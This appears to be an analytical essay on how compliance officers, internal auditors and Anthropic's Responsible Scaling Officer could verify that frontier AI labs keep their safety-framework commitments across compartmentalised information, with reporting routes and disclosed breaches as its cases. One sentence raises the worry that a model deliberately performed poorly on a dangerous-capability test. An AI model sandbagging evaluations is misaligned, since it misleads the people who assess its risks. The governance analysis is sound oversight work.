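# Compliance officers with access across compartments as designated witnesses at AI labs

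## What a designated witness is for

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable AI systems, and they have published promises about how they will keep those systems from causing catastrophic harm. Outsiders see little of the evidence on whether the companies keep these promises. Many employees don't see much of it either, because the companies also restrict sensitive information internally. One remedy is for a company to appoint a designated witness, who has access to check whether it keeps its promises and a duty to report if it does not. Banks and other regulated firms have long employed compliance officers and internal auditors for similar work.

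The promises appear in documents called safety frameworks, where a developer states which risks it will test its models for and which safeguards it will apply. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies with a published framework by May 2025. Anthropic published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that do not yet exist when it writes the rules but could emerge quickly.

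Some of the commitments are easy to check against dates and records. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses only internally could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Checking other commitments requires judgement. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance (whether the company did what it promised) from adequacy (whether the promise was good enough). A designated witness deals mainly with compliance, which a company can achieve even when its promise is weak.

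### Who wants the evidence

A rival may want a designated witness's evidence because the rival's restraint depends on it. Anthropic has made some of its commitments conditional on being confident that other developers are taking similar precautions, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. If each company holds back only when it can see the others holding back, believable evidence from inside one company changes what the others do.

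Regulators have a stake because the frameworks now overlap with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 explaining how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When a company cites a practice as its way of meeting a legal duty, a regulator has reason to ask whether the company actually follows it.

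The board of directors can question executives, but it still needs a witness because most directors work part-time and depend on what those executives tell them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes this dependence in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, when board members reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett warns against leaning on those reports and doubts that anyone can say what an internal auditor would have changed. More generally, a framework may require a developer to pause if its safeguards fall short. Because a pause is extremely expensive, the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are fine.

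### Compartments

Ordinary employees could in principle watch for broken promises themselves, but under the need-to-know rule they get sensitive information only if their work requires it. A company that applies the rule strictly divides this information into compartments, each open only to people the company has approved for it, whatever their rank or general clearance.

Anthropic (2026) includes a plan of this sort, dated October 15, 2024, on its policy-updates page. The plan provides for several clearance levels and "granular, per-role permission sets" to control who can see information such as training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before a training run). It also calls for "multi-tier compartmentalization controls based on asset type" to limit the damage that an intruder, or an employee who turns against the company, can do. Anthropic labelled these descriptions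 non-binding, so they are better evidence of the intended design than of what the company has built, though it noted that many of the security measures were already in place. The 2026 policy also separates staff by clearance. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, while "regular-clearance" staff receive a version with minimal redactions.

In the same policy, Anthropic says that any developer whose AI can automate research on a large scale should probably adopt internal compartmentalization strong enough to constrain even the chief executive. This secrecy protects the public from theft and sabotage. It also makes a developer's promises harder to check, and the developer cannot solve that problem by giving up the protection.

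Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before any employee uses it. On March 3, the tools team switches the company's programmers to a new model. On March 10, the testing team finishes the test. The company has broken its promise, and nobody knows. The tools team can't open the test records, which describe dangerous capabilities, and assumes that testing finished long ago. The testers can't see which models the programmers are running and assume that nobody is using this one yet. Each team could honestly sign a statement that it did its job. Neither can report the breach, because recognizing it requires both dates and each team knows only one.

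### Five tasks

A designated witness who is to catch this breach, and make the catch count, has five things to do.

The witness must gain access to both dates, which are held in two compartments. The witness must also know that both compartments exist, because people can't request files they don't know about.

Then the witness must recognise a breach, which can be hard even with the two dates side by side. The tools team may reply that a trial among programmers is not "use", or the testers that they tested a slightly earlier version in February. Anthropic found both clear and ambiguous cases when it reviewed its first year under the RSP. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which clearly missed the deadline. It had also replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy, which was a breach only on one reading of an ambiguous text. Anthropic judged that all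 the instances it found posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

Having recognised the breach, the witness must report it to someone who has the power to act and did not make the decision in question. The witness must also withstand pressure, which may range from a colleague's plea not to delay a launch over a paperwork problem to a threat to the witness's job.

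Last, people outside the lab must believe the witness. This is hard because the proof usually has to stay in its compartment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Rivals and the public then have to rely on somebody's word, and they will ask who pays that person.

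The tasks depend on one another. To be useful, a witness needs both to see all the records and to withstand pressure. The following sections examine these tasks in AI companies, in the law and in older industries.

### Three lines of defence

Large companies already split the work of checking themselves, commonly under a scheme called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the scheme to AI companies. It puts the research and product teams, who build the models and manage the risks that come with them, in the first line. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board instead of to management. Outside auditors and regulators are separate from all three lines.

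Which line a person belongs to depends more on their power to decide than on their job title. Schuett counts a compliance team as second line if it only advises, and as first line if it is responsible for making sure the company complies. By that test, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is at least partly first line, because the officer approves model deployments as well as receiving reports of noncompliance.

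The table sets out the roles that people most often run together.

| Role | Employer | Access | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | The developer | Whatever the company opens to the compliance office, often through the teams it monitors | Run the system by which the company obeys its rules |
| Risk officer | The developer | Risk information from across the company | Tell the chief executive and board how large the risks are |
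| Internal auditor | Usually the developer, with a reporting line to the board | In principle, all records, systems and staff needed for an audit | Tell the board how far it can trust what managers report |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside body | Close to an employee's, on agreed terms | Assess the risks independently and publish findings |
| Ordinary whistleblower | The developer | Only what the job happens to require | None to go looking; the person chooses whether to speak |

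The risk officer and the internal auditor are the easiest pair to confuse. In Schuett's account, the risk officer might tell the board that a danger is low, while the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, might tell it that the method behind that estimate is flawed. The embedded evaluator is the newest of the five. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving such evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The two-team case shows the limit of relying on a whistleblower, who needs to have stumbled on the whole of a breach.

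The three lines model is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, which Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed it, although the survey left out respondents who had never heard of it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole model reduces risk, only studies of internal audit. One of these surveyed chief audit executives at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the study measured perceived rather than actual changes in risk. Critics also argue that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. This objection seems to me stronger at an AI developer with many compartments than at a bank.

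### Schuett's case for internal audit

In 2023 Schuett argued that the third line, internal audit, was the one AI developers most obviously lacked. Schuett found no public evidence that any frontier developer had this function, but acknowledged that some might have one they had not disclosed. Big technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet did seem to have internal auditors, but according to the 2022 article, such teams often neglect the risks AI poses to society.

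Under this proposal, an internal audit team would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the developer was following its safety framework or complying only superficially. It would give the board information that had not passed through the executives. It could also take reports from whistleblowers, who might trust it more than a unit under management and could speak to it without sending secrets outside the company. Schuett admits that auditors do not typically take such reports.

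Schuett names several weaknesses in the proposal. Audits slow people down, and few candidates know both auditing and AI. Senior managers can also capture the auditors, who then serve the people they are supposed to check. Schuett suggests adding outside reviewers to counter capture, which amounts to conceding that internal auditors cannot vouch for their own independence.

Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a team. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, partly with the EU code of practice in mind. Under Commitment 8 of the code, signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management works, but they can choose who assesses it.

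Much of the answer from Gomez and colleagues concerns an auditor's access to information, which they sort into four kinds. In the two-team case, structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, would reveal the promise and the person responsible for it. Procedural documents would describe how the testers run the test. An auditor could read all of this and find nothing wrong, because the two dates are in operational records, such as interviews and incident files, or in technical ones, such as system logs. Developers are most reluctant to share these two kinds. Gomez and colleagues conclude that without operational information an auditor can confirm that a safeguard is well designed but not that it works. Where a company withholds technical information, they want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

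Audits may also come too late. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, whereas Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A yearly audit might not reach the March breach until several newer models had come out. Continuous automated checks could catch it the same day if someone had connected them to both teams' logs.

Outsiders may also doubt the result, since, as Gomez and colleagues note, they may see in-house auditors as "marking one's own homework". Several later and parallel proposals therefore call for outside reviewers. Homewood and colleagues want independent firms to review compliance with safety frameworks, and suggest that employees may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends the idea to outside audits of a company's safety and security practices as a whole, not just its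 individual models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes four assurance levels, with outside auditors having deep access for months at a time from the second level up.

Outsiders are easier to believe, but every outsider with deep access is one more person who could leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise: the developer would keep its own chief audit executive and bring in specialists for particular audits. The most sensitive material could stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone. The specialists would then work partly from that person's answers. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risks, relying mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and not inspecting most of the underlying evidence directly.

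## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the route of a noncompliance report

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a designated witness is its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a post that dates from the company's first safety framework in September 2023. Anthropic has changed the role several times since. At first the officer mainly reported problems to the board and the trustees. Today the officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and the officer also receives reports that the company has broken its policy. The same person can therefore help approve a release, interpret the policy and investigate a complaint about either decision.

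### The office from 2023 to 2026

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the officer would make sure that the company carried out its commitments. The officer would also report on progress every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that helps choose the board. Each report had to note deficiencies explicitly, and the officer had to report sooner if the company substantially failed to carry out the policy. At the time of Britain's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic described the trustees as outside experts with no financial stake in the company.

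Anthropic expanded the officer's duties in October 2024, with version 2.0. By version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic listed seven of them, and the officer had become a decision-maker. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic lists six, while noting that the officer may have others:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, fit the policy
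- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it devotes enough resources to it
- receiving and dealing with reports of possible noncompliance
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

Version 3.0 dropped the officer's duty to promptly notify the board of noncompliance that posed a material risk. Anthropic still promises the board that notice, but no longer names the officer as the person who must give it. This may be only a drafting change, but if the notice never comes, there is no longer one person whose stated job was to send it.

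Version 2.2 also let the officer act alone to order a full round of dangerous-capability tests on a model that the ordinary rules would have exempted, or to limit further training when a model had only just stayed below a danger threshold. Anthropic removed both powers in version 3.0, when it replaced the testing rules they belonged to.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
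|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on releases | Not among the officer's stated duties | The officer and the chief executive | The officer and the chief executive |
| What the board and LTBT receive | Test results, promptly | The decision, before the company goes ahead | The decision, promptly after approval |
| Who receives reports from staff | Anthropic promises a policy for later | The officer, or board members if the report concerns the officer | The officer or another executive, with a board member if the report concerns the officer |
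| Who hears about breaches | The board and the LTBT | The board | The board |
| What the public hears about reports | No promise | Periodic information | A notice, if Anthropic chooses |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for going ahead. Colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the officer then approve it and decide what it means for development and deployment. Version 3.0 called for comments from "separate internal reviewers", but Anthropic now promises only to solicit internal feedback.

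Anthropic does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. On a literal reading of the policy, a decision needs both to agree, which would give the officer a veto. The strength of that veto depends on who can replace the officer, which the policy also leaves open.

The board and the trustees used to learn of a decision before the company acted on it. They now learn of it promptly after the two executives approve the Risk Report. Anthropic introduced one exception in version 3.0. The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report if a decision to go ahead with a risky release relies in major part on the argument that rivals' models are already about as dangerous, so Anthropic's own adds little risk.

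### What the trustees gained and lost

Version 3.2 expanded the LTBT's powers again on April 29, 2026. The trustees can now request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs their approval for its choice of outside reviewers, whereas previously it only had to consult them. It must brief them regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

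Since version 3.0, the trustees have also been able to trigger an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must obtain this review when the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each declare that the public version omits such information, so the trustees don't need the officer's agreement.

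However, the trustees are less assured of hearing about breaches of the policy than they were in 2023. The officer's original quarterly report, with its list of deficiencies, went to them as well as to the board. Under versions 2.2 and 3.4, Anthropic promises updates on noncompliance only to the board. The company could raise a breach in one of the new briefings, but it has not promised to cover noncompliance there. The trustees can request a review of a Risk Report, but they may not know that an employee has reported one of its claims as false.

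### Access, removal and the people in the post

None of the four versions gives the officer a right of access to every compartment, protects the officer from removal, sets a term of office, or states who appoints and dismisses the officer. Anthropic may have settled some of these points internally, but outsiders cannot rely on arrangements they have not seen.

The officer must see a good deal of sensitive material, because nobody can sensibly approve an unredacted Risk Report without reading it. But the report contains only what its drafters knew about and chose to include, so an officer who wants to check it has to ask for the underlying records. A request may be enough if the officer has enough standing in the company, but an explicit right of access would matter if a team refused.

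In version 3.0, Anthropic planned a system that could work across compartments. The company would log all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by insiders. It called this goal an "eyes on everything" state. In the March example, such a system could put the two dates side by side. But Anthropic listed it among its measures for AI that can automate research, and did not assign it to the RSO or promise the officer access to the logs.

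Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer. AI Productivity, a technology news site, reported that another co-founder, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, took over with the October 2024 update while McCandlish remained chief technology officer. McCandlish held the post again by November 2026. The date of that second handover does not seem to be public, which is odd because the officer is supposed to vouch for the company.

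Founders have advantages as witnesses because they know the business, colleagues answer their questions, and a chief executive would find it awkward to push one aside. But they are also some of the people whose decisions most need checking. On almost any reading of the scheme, a chief science officer belongs to the first line of defence, the teams that build the models.

Anthropic sets a stricter standard for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports than for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The reviewers, everyone above them in their reporting chain and their organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company. No founder could meet this standard, and it would be unreasonable to expect an executive to meet it, but the contrast shows how far the officer is from Anthropic's own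 idea of a disinterested reader.

### What counts as a breach

The officer's work also depends on how firm the company's commitments are. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A commitment this definite lets a witness check whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the safeguards were ready and whether the company paused.

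In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace, and said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and described its contents as public goals and "not hard commitments".

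An employee can still report that Anthropic published a Risk Report late, or that a safeguard described in one does not exist. But missing a roadmap goal breaks the policy only if the company then fails to disclose the miss or, perhaps, quietly lowers the goal. Anthropic may be right that softer goals are more honest than promises it might have to abandon, but they give the officer fewer clear breaches to find and more questions of judgement to answer, and the officer also makes the judgement calls.

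### One report, step by step

Suppose the breach imagined earlier happened at Anthropic, and the promise to test models before employees used them was part of the RSP. The testing team finished on March 10. On March 12, one of the testers hears a programmer mention having used the new model since March 3, and so learns that the programmer started using it a week before testing was finished.

Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy governs what happens next. Anthropic released the current version internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24. That version was still on its website in early December.

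The tester can first ask informally whether this might be a violation, an option Anthropic added in the February version. Some employees who would never file a formal complaint will use it, and many worries will turn out to be misunderstandings that a short conversation can clear up. But an informal inquiry does not count as a report, so if somebody tells the tester that a trial among programmers isn't really "use" and the tester accepts this, the formal process never starts.

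If the tester isn't satisfied, they can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that analyses whistleblowing policies, Anthropic uses NAVEX, which supplies reporting systems to employers, for the hotline. A case manager takes in the report, which then goes to the RSO or another named leader. Under the RSP, at least one of the available recipients must be an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

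Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, and by default the RSO conducts the investigation. In the March case, the investigator would need records showing when the programmers gained access to the model and when the testers finished, and would also have to decide what "use" means. If the report proves correct, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action, and it must document both the report and its findings.

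Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it found groundless. It tells the board promptly when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Our late test probably wouldn't qualify, since the model eventually passed it. The directors might therefore not learn until June about something that happened in early March, and by then Anthropic could be close to releasing another model.

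Anthropic says that it "may provide public notice" of a substantiated and material breach, so the company can choose not to disclose one. Version 2.2 of the policy made a firmer promise to periodically release information about internal reports of possible noncompliance. The governance section of version 3.0 does not repeat that promise.

### How the route changed

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to creating a reporting system that allowed anonymous reports, as part of reaching ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. By 2024, employees could report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees with smaller questions sometimes posted them in the company's Slack channels. This is quick and lets many colleagues see the answer, but it doesn't produce a report for the board.

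Version 2.2 kept the RSO as the recipient of reports and required a way to take reports about the RSO's conduct to one or more directors. Anthropic published the reporting policy in December 2025, while version 2.2 was still in force. The February 2026 revision widened the choice of channels, added the informal inquiry and aligned the policy with version 3.0.

Two of these changes matter. The RSO is no longer the only ordinary recipient of an employee's report, and the quarterly update to the board now covers all reports. Under version 2.2, the RSO was to tell the board about "substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends", so the officer could decide that a case was insubstantial and leave it out. Directors can now see which reports the investigators dismissed and can ask, for example, why five complaints about the same team were dismissed.

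The board's update covers reports, however, so it need not mention an informal inquiry that somebody answered before it became a report. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by counting informal inquiries and telling the board how many there were and what each was about, without names.

### Where the route could fail

A weakness of this arrangement is that the person responsible for carrying out the policy also investigates, by default, whether the company has carried it out. Suppose the RSO approved the internal release on March 3, honestly believing that the testers had finished. An investigation would have to establish why the RSO believed this. Under the last of the six duties, the RSO can also decide that a trial among programmers does not count as use, in which case there would be no breach to explain.

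One reason for this arrangement is that the RSO knows the policy best and can order a fix the same day. Most reports are also likely to concern paperwork or misunderstandings, and sending each one to outside lawyers would discourage people from reporting. An investigator who had no part in the work might also need weeks to learn what the RSO already knows.

The safeguard against self-investigation covers only reports that concern the RSO's own conduct, which must go to a board member. A report that the tools team used an untested model concerns the tools team, so it falls outside the safeguard even if the RSO approved the release and was supposed to oversee the team's compliance. The tester may not know who approved the release. The tester could send the report to the other executive instead, but would need a reason to, and the evidence for that reason may be in a compartment the tester can't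 enter.

The other executive's independence is limited too. An executive who doesn't report to the RSO may well report to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. If a complaint challenges one of their joint decisions, both of the usual recipients have a superior or a colleague to protect. Barring people from investigating reports about decisions they approved would remove much of the problem.

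Anthropic's policy keeps technical details out of noncompliance reports. This is sensible, because a report passes through a case manager and perhaps an outside company's hotline, and descriptions of dangerous capabilities should not go through those channels. The rule does little harm in the March case, where two dates and the name of a model are enough to start an inquiry. But many serious concerns are technical. An employee may believe that a test was badly designed, or that a model deliberately performed poorly on it. Without the details, the employee can report only that something is wrong with a test, and the investigator must find the evidence. This makes the investigator's access to compartments more important, and Anthropic has not promised the RSO that access.

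Leaving out the details does help to protect anonymous reporters. If only six people know a fact, a report that contains it reveals that one of the six wrote it. Compartments make this worse by shrinking the group of people who could have known. Even a report made through an anonymous hotline shows what its writer knew. A tester who reports both dates in the March case narrows the possible reporters to people who work on testing and talk to programmers.

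If the internal route fails, an employee can report to outsiders, but the policy protects such reports only when they concern violations of law. A breach of the RSP is not necessarily illegal. Anthropic describes the RSP as a voluntary framework and says that it handles legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents, which the next section covers. An employee who correctly told a regulator that Anthropic had breached the RSP could therefore have no protection under the reporting policy.

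Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The promise does not mention confidentiality, so an employee may be free to say that Anthropic broke a commitment but unable to reveal the records that would prove it.

AIWI's main criticism is that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other misconduct, including many violations of law, falls under separate policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote its analysis. Outsiders cannot assess those policies, and an employee who isn't sure whether a problem breaches the RSP, the law or both has to work out which document applies. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

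AIWI also found that the policy may cover more people than its introduction suggests. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate its models. If so, an outside evaluator who notices a breach can use the same route as an employee.

Anthropic's public policy promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, but it makes no similar promise to the RSO. An RSO who confirms the March breach and recommends withdrawing the model therefore lacks the written assurance given to the tester who reported it, even though the RSO's finding would harm the company far more than the tester's suspicion.

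### The four shortfalls of 2024

Anthropic has not published a list of the noncompliance reports it has received, so outsiders have to judge the system by the failures the company has disclosed. It disclosed the first set in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted four shortfalls. Two of them, the tests that finished three days late and the replaced test tasks, are described above. The other two concern whether the tests were adequate for their purpose.

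Some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it attempt a task several times and keeping the best attempt, or having it reason step by step before it answers. Without these methods, a test may suggest that a model can't do something dangerous that a determined user could get it to do. Anthropic considered the risk of substantially underestimating a model's abilities low and said that it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

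The last shortfall concerned a safety margin. Under version 1.0, Anthropic tested a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as extra computing power. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

The sixfold safety margin had to be larger than the fourfold interval between tests. In a hypothetical case where the dangerous level is 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model at 99 units passes its test, and the company keeps training until the next test at 396. The model fails that test while still well short of 600, so the company can stop in time. This works only if someone knows where the warning point lies. Otherwise, a model might pass one test and go beyond the dangerous level before the next.

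In one area of risk, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish that margin. It relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident estimates. The company judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions in future. This shortfall seems more important than the three-day delay, though the delay is easier to describe and prove.

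Anthropic credited all four discoveries to its own review, not to reports from staff. This is some evidence that the company looks for its own breaches, including ones outsiders could not have found, but it is weak evidence about the reporting route, which may not have been used.

Anthropic dealt with three of the four partly by changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the wording about test tasks and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and that nobody could measure the margin reliably. Keeping a rule that nobody could follow would not have made anyone safer.

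The RSO both tracks breaches and proposes amendments, so the officer can respond to a breach by asking for an easier rule. The board must approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes what it altered. These steps make such changes visible but don't prevent them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights. The company argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by a few employees. It first deployed models with ASL-3 safeguards the same month. A witness checking compliance with the amended standard would have had no breach to report on this point, even if they disagreed with the amendment.

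### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14. The company uses classifiers, automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The first models with these filters came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters were missing from the platforms where contractors talk with the models to provide feedback.

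About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted them. One of the company's main defences against requests for help with a weapon was missing for this whole group, though the figures do not show that anyone made such a request.

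The Next Web considered this the most serious thing in the document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary, noted that Anthropic had failed to spot the gap earlier and retroactively revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk because of the disclosure. The company still rated that risk no higher than "low".

Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends mainly on version 2.2, which was in force for most of the period. That version required the company to defend models in this tier against persistent attempts at misuse, by internal users as well as customers. As an exception, Anthropic could give trusted users a model with weaker safeguards if it set criteria for trusting them and demonstrated that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, gave equivalent assurance. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, also combined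 the classifiers with controlled exemptions for trusted users.

If Anthropic did not notice that the classifiers were off, the gap was probably a breach of version 2.2, even if the contractors were trustworthy and the actual danger was small. Anthropic could argue that vetted contractors were the kind of trusted users who could be exempted, but an exemption required the company to decide to switch the classifiers off for them and to show beforehand that other controls would be enough. It can hardly have done either without noticing that the classifiers were off.

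Whether Anthropic classed the gap as noncompliance is a separate question, as is who found it. The disclosure establishes that the gap lasted eleven months and then ended, but not that the RSO discovered it or that anybody filed a report. How the gap was found affects what can be concluded about the office from this episode. If an employee noticed the problem and reported it, the reporting route worked once somebody had the necessary information. If the RSO's own checks found it, those checks work slowly. If an engineer came across it while fixing something else, the formal system did not help find it.

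In any of these cases, several checks had already missed the problem. Version 2.2 required the chief executive and the RSO to decide whether the ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, based on a report on how the company had implemented them. Anthropic had also promised regular internal reviews of its compliance. In February 2026 it published its first Risk Report while the contractor traffic was still unfiltered. The annual outside review it promised might not have helped either, because that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

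The failure resembles the March example. It would have been easy to find out where the classifiers were running and where people were using the models, but somebody had to compare the two lists. Gomez and colleagues saw this danger in audits without operational information. The documents about the classifiers could have been flawless while an entire channel went without them. A right to enter every compartment would have helped only if the officer had thought to look at the feedback platforms. An inventory of every place where people could reach a model, checked automatically against the classifiers' logs, would have been more useful than another signature on the safeguards report.

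The 50,000 contractors could see the model's answers, but very few of them could have recognised a breach. A contractor who received an answer that a classifier should have blocked would have needed to know that the classifier existed and that Anthropic had promised to run it. Contractors employed through a vendor might also have been unable to use the noncompliance route.

Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad but was surprised that Anthropic chose to describe them all, and so thought moderately better of the company.

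Anthropic had probably committed itself to disclosing the classifier gap, though. Since version 3.0 it has promised that each Risk Report will describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. If the February report presented the classifiers as a working defence, the August report had to correct that. Mowshowitz's favourable verdict also presumed that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outside readers have to presume this, because only the chief executive and the RSO, who approved the report, and the employees cleared to read the full version could confirm it.

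## Similar roles at other developers and what the law requires

Anthropic gives one executive most of the work of a designated witness. OpenAI spreads similar work across an advisory group, a compliance team and a committee of the board. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers, including both companies, to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to give their safety staff an anonymous way to report breaches. New York and the European Union have their own rules, and a bill in Congress would protect AI whistleblowers across the United States.

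### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of senior staff from across the company. It oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The group belongs to the second line of defence by Schuett's test, because it advises but does not decide. Anthropic's RSO has more formal power, but also more reason to defend a release that turns out to have been a mistake.

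The board committee can require new safeguards or stop a model's release altogether, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before a final review. His testimony is better evidence than a policy document because it describes a power the committee has used. Still, the committee can ask only about problems it has some reason to suspect.

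OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, mentions the chief compliance officer once, in a list of seven people and groups who may propose changes to it. The framework also promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether OpenAI's risk managers follow it, but does not specify who carries out the reviews, which records the reviewers may open or who the chief compliance officer reports to. The legal department runs the process for updating the framework. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for complying with the European code.

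OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, is newer and bears more directly on the March example, in which programmers used a model a week before the testers had finished with it. The company requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review could show one person both when staff would start using the model and when testing would finish. If the company's systems also blocked access until the reviewer signed, the breach could hardly happen by accident. Preventing it would be better than having a witness discover it later, though someone would still have to check that no team had bypassed the review.

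OpenAI's rules are also changing quickly. In August 2026 the company described its original Preparedness Framework as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The company was still writing the framework for this. A witness who checks compliance at such a time may find that the company has followed a rule it no longer considers adequate.

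### What happens to a report at OpenAI

OpenAI staff can report a breach anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024. The compliance team runs it. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), dated January 12, explains the process and applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. The company promises that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter.

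The policy has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. For a report of misconduct, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. The investigator then gathers documents, interviews people and tries to decide whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days.

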